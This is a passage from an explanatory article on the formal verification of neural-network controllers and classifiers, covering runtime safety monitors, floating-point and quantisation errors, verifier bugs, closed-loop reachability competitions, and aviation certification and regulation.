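|---|---|
| 40 | −5 only |
| 50 | −5 to −2.35 |
| 60 | −5 to 0 |
| 70 | −5 to 2 |

Clipping allows any output from −5 to 2 at every gap. The safe set must therefore depend on the input, and the claim to prove becomes f(x) ∈ S(x) for every x in X. The image alone isn't enough to prove this because it doesn't show which input produced which output, so a verifier has to bound the inputs and outputs together.

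A monitor can check each decision against the condition and brake fully whenever the network's choice doesn't meet it. Full braking keeps the quantity p − v²/10 constant, so a car that starts with enough room to stop always has enough. Control engineers call such a quantity a *control barrier function*. Newcomb and Ochoa explain that every state where the function's value is safe must have at least one available action that keeps it safe.

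The monitor still needs correct values for the gap and the speed. One system in their review locates objects with a small detector trained on a handful of labelled images, then replaces unsafe actions. If the detector gets an object's position wrong, the monitor checks the wrong situation. The fallback must also be safe, but hard braking on a motorway endangers the car behind, which the formula ignores.

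### When the installed program differs from the proof

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation. Suppose a program stores the hidden units of the example network as 32-bit numbers and adds them in 64 bits. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.000000083, it rounds h1 to 1.00000012 and h2 to 0.99999994, so the output is 2.00000006, even though the proof that y never exceeds 2 is correct for real numbers.

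A small safety margin would cover this error, but rounding can cause larger errors when large numbers cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Reordering the sum to 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both. Hardware that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the installed network may give different outputs for the same input.

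Szász and colleagues proved that an interval computed by adding numbers in one order can fail to contain the result of adding them in another. They also built test networks whose behaviour changed with the precision or order of the arithmetic. One of them classified 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of test network. Someone has to build such a network deliberately, so the result matters most when the weights come from an untrusted supplier.

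Verifiers can also be wrong about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown how to search for inputs to a pretrained network that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated how large this problem is in practice for a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. The certifier guarantees that no input change of size ε can alter a network's answer if the highest score leads every other score by more than Lε, where L is a proved limit on how much the lead can change per unit of input change.

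For three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only when ε was between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, far too small to matter. At the usual values of ε, a search around the test images found none. Murray then altered the weights of the digit network so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within ε that the network classified differently. The same experiment on a network for colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent.

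Murray's remedy adds a term D to the condition:

lead > Lε + D

D bounds the total effect of rounding on the lead, at the original input and at every input within ε of it. A larger L could not account for this effect, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that runs the test has not been formally proved correct. The test takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates, except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the lost certificates.

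*Quantisation*, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, can change a network much more. The altered example network has an extra unit, 100 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), and a maximum output of 3. If a chip stores the constant 1.99 as a multiple of 1/16, rounding to the nearest value gives 2, and the unit never becomes active. Rounding down gives 1.9375, and the maximum output rises to 8.25. Engineers therefore have to verify the quantised network instead of the original. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic could make a sound proof easier, because its rounding error has a known limit.

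Another approach is to verify the program's source code, including its arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11 per cent and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

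One of the test cases was the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A proof that relied on the function always rising would therefore not cover the installed program.

Enumerating a small input domain avoids these problems as long as the installed program always produces the same output for the same input.

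### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and an unfinished tool called Agate had 955. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks with known counterexamples that the usual searches do not find. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, and helped developers fix one in a library that the first two share.

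Rounding makes it hard to say which answers are wrong. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the domain. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

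Proving a whole verifier correct is not realistic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the direct verification of a mature one close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. For the claim that the example network never exceeds 2 on the square, the proof could be this table:

| Case | Output | Inequalities that give y ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|
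| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | x1 ≤ 1, counted twice |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | None needed |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities add up. It doesn't have to search for the right cases, which is the slow part of verification.

Real proofs can be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed facts that a verifier had derived but that were unnecessary for the proof. Their best method cut proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but made verification 7 to 20 per cent slower.

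The checker must be more trustworthy than the verifier. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect it too. Researchers have since checked Marabou's proofs with Imandra, a language in which they can also prove the checker sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) replaces long pen-and-paper arguments with automatic proofs that a bounding rule, such as the upper line for a ReLU unit, is sound for every network.

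A rounding analysis is still necessary, because if the proof is about an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic, even a perfect checker confirms only that the ideal network is safe.

### When outputs change the next inputs

Even a correct bound on the installed program covers only a single decision. A controller's output moves the machine, and the machine's new state becomes the next input. A closed-loop verifier follows this cycle with sets:

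1. Start with the set of possible states.
2. Bound the network's outputs for that set.
3. Enclose every state the machine can reach under those outputs before the next decision.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, then repeat from step 2.

Bounds can get looser with each control step. Suppose a controller moves a cart from position x to x − u, with u = x/2, so the distance from zero halves each time. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A method that treats x and u as independent puts the next position in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, its bound on the distance from zero is about 58, while the true limit is about 0.001. Good tools therefore carry the dependence between state and output from one step to the next.

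In the 2026 competition for such tools, four entrants attempted 12 benchmarks. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* gives their results, some of which appear below.

| Task | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead slows down | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle, ordinary controller | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s |
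| The same, with a controller trained on sets of states | 6 s | All four proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 s | CORA proved it after shrinking each starting range to 40% |
| Approach another spacecraft within a speed limit | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The networks are small, with at most a thousand units, and many of the starting regions are narrow. In the car example, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. The spacecraft task remains unsolved because its speed limit depends on distance, which makes the safety condition nonlinear. The pole task is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and each step can loosen the bound.

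The results also depend on assumptions about everything outside the network. In a collision-avoidance task, an aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below. At an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved the encounter safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same network, they found a violation if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

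The result can also depend on how often the controller acts. Three tools proved a pendulum controller correct when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

### Safety with no time limit

A proof that covers 5 seconds is not enough for a car that drives for hours. Teuber and colleagues obtained a guarantee with no time limit by linking a control proof to a network check:

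1. Prove that every controller that follows a certain rule keeps the machine safe indefinitely. They do this in differential dynamic logic, which can describe continuous motion and separate decisions together.
2. Turn the rule into a formula that gives the permitted actions in each state.
3. Use a network verifier to prove that the network's output satisfies the formula for every state in the region that the control proof covers.

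In the braking example, the region contains every state with p ≥ v²/10. If the network satisfies the formula given earlier, a car that starts in the region is still there a second later. The same argument applies to every second after that. The check covers the whole input domain but involves only one decision, so no error accumulates over time.

The formula contains squares, which ordinary network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace each curved condition with linear approximations, run an ordinary verifier on the resulting problems, and do an exact check of any region where the approximate check fails. They proved that a vertical collision-avoidance network is safe indefinitely in some scenarios. In others, they found violations and listed every region where they occur.

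The control proof applies only where the assumptions of its model hold. The cruise-control model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so the guarantee no longer applies once that car brakes.

### Joining proofs, samples and judgement

A safety case has to combine these proofs with evidence about the world. One example is a system that warns pilots when the runway is too short for them to stop. In a 2025 talk for Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban considers a small network that replaces a slower calculation of the braking distance. Wrongly allowing a landing is dangerous, while wrongly telling the pilots to go around and try again wastes time and fuel.

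Urban's toy version has 12 hidden units and six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that the first of two outputs always exceeds the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the difference between the outputs to the range from −6,171 to 5,000. Because this range includes zero, the analysis can't prove the property and raises an alarm.

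The alarm is false. Two units in the last hidden layer can lower the difference, and interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 1,054 and 191 for them. Calculating from the weights and accounting for how the units depend on one another lowers those bounds to 819 and 10, so the difference is always at least about 950.

For a real system, a tight bound of this kind would support only one of several claims:

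| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The input ranges cover every permitted landing | Aircraft limits and expert review | Judgement |
| The network's distance is at most 30 m shorter than the original calculation's | Verifier with a checked proof | Proved |
| Rounding shortens it by at most 1 m more | Error analysis of the installed program | Proved, if the precision and order of operations are known |
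| The original calculation is at most 120 m too short on 99% of landings | Flight tests | Sampled, with 95% confidence |
| The crew has time to go around after a warning | Simulator trials and expert review | Sampled and judged |

With these invented figures, the system should add 151 metres to each predicted distance before comparing it with the runway. Of that margin, 31 metres cover every input in the domain, but the other 120 cover only 99 per cent of landings, with 95 per cent confidence, so the claim about the whole system can be no stronger.

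The same holds for probabilities. If the network is proved safe on X, then

P(hazard) ≤ P(input outside X) + P(model error too large) + P(equipment fault)

The proof reduces the network's contribution to zero but leaves the other three terms unchanged. If inputs fall outside X on one flight in 10,000, the proof cannot support a target of one hazard in a billion flights without a monitor for such inputs and a safe fallback.

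In April 2023, Collins and EASA, the European aviation regulator, published a joint study of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment. According to Cofer, they used statistical methods to check the quality of the data and formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. They then matched the formal methods to EASA's assurance objectives.

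Cofer uses *stability* for what earlier sections called local robustness, and *robustness* for good behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain. *Monotonicity* might mean that more wear never lengthens the predicted life. Proving this is useful because nobody has a formula for the true remaining life. But a monotonic network can still overestimate every part's life by a year, so the safety argument also needs test data.

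### What the rules ask for in late 2026

EASA's rules for AI are still a proposal. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency published its first draft in November 2025 and took comments until March, but had not published its responses as of September 2026. The draft sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA's concept paper of June 2026 extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which a human may not be present.

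Industry groups in the United States and Europe are writing a companion standard, AS6983. In the 2023 outline that Cofer presents, developers first define the operational design domain and show that the training data represent it. They then look for unintended behaviour between training examples, around them, and near the edge of the domain. Finally, they must show that the implementation preserves the trained model's properties on the hardware that will run it. Developers would have to address rounding and quantisation in this last step.

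Cofer thought in 2023 that simple networks, meaning those that take a few measured inputs with known limits and not images, could be certified even for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. The developer would have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing. For functions whose failure has only minor effects, Cofer suggested that black-box testing might be enough. Complex vision networks could not yet meet the requirements for more critical functions.

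The functional-safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 recommend techniques according to how much safety depends on the software. The semi-formal descriptions that ISO 26262 recommends can specify what a network should do, but they do not limit what the trained network can output.

Structural test coverage, as explained earlier, is poor evidence for a network. Cofer points out that tracing each part of the program back to a requirement does not help either, because no one chose an individual layer, weight or line of code to meet a requirement.

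### What is still missing

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that verification is orders of magnitude behind current perception models, based on the small image sets researchers used to compare verifiers in 2023. Faster tools have appeared since, but each check still concerns a single photograph. The Academies argue that changes such as bad weather matter more in most applications than small disturbances to pixels, and suggest using generative models to describe such changes. They see no feasible way to scale existing methods to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, including language models.

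The Academies find a larger gap in evaluating complete systems. Most machine-learning research measures a model's accuracy on one task, and there is little guidance on evaluating a model once engineers have built it into a machine and put it to use. They also want separate safety measures for particular tasks and operating conditions, because a general performance score is usually not enough to judge safety.

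Newcomb and Ochoa's review of research from 2020 to mid-2025 reaches similar conclusions about formal methods. The 46 studies it covers concentrate on small and medium-sized networks, and many test their methods only on narrow benchmarks, not in the real world. Nearly all apply formal methods after training, when a failed proof can no longer influence what the network learns. Only seven explicitly discuss their own limitations.
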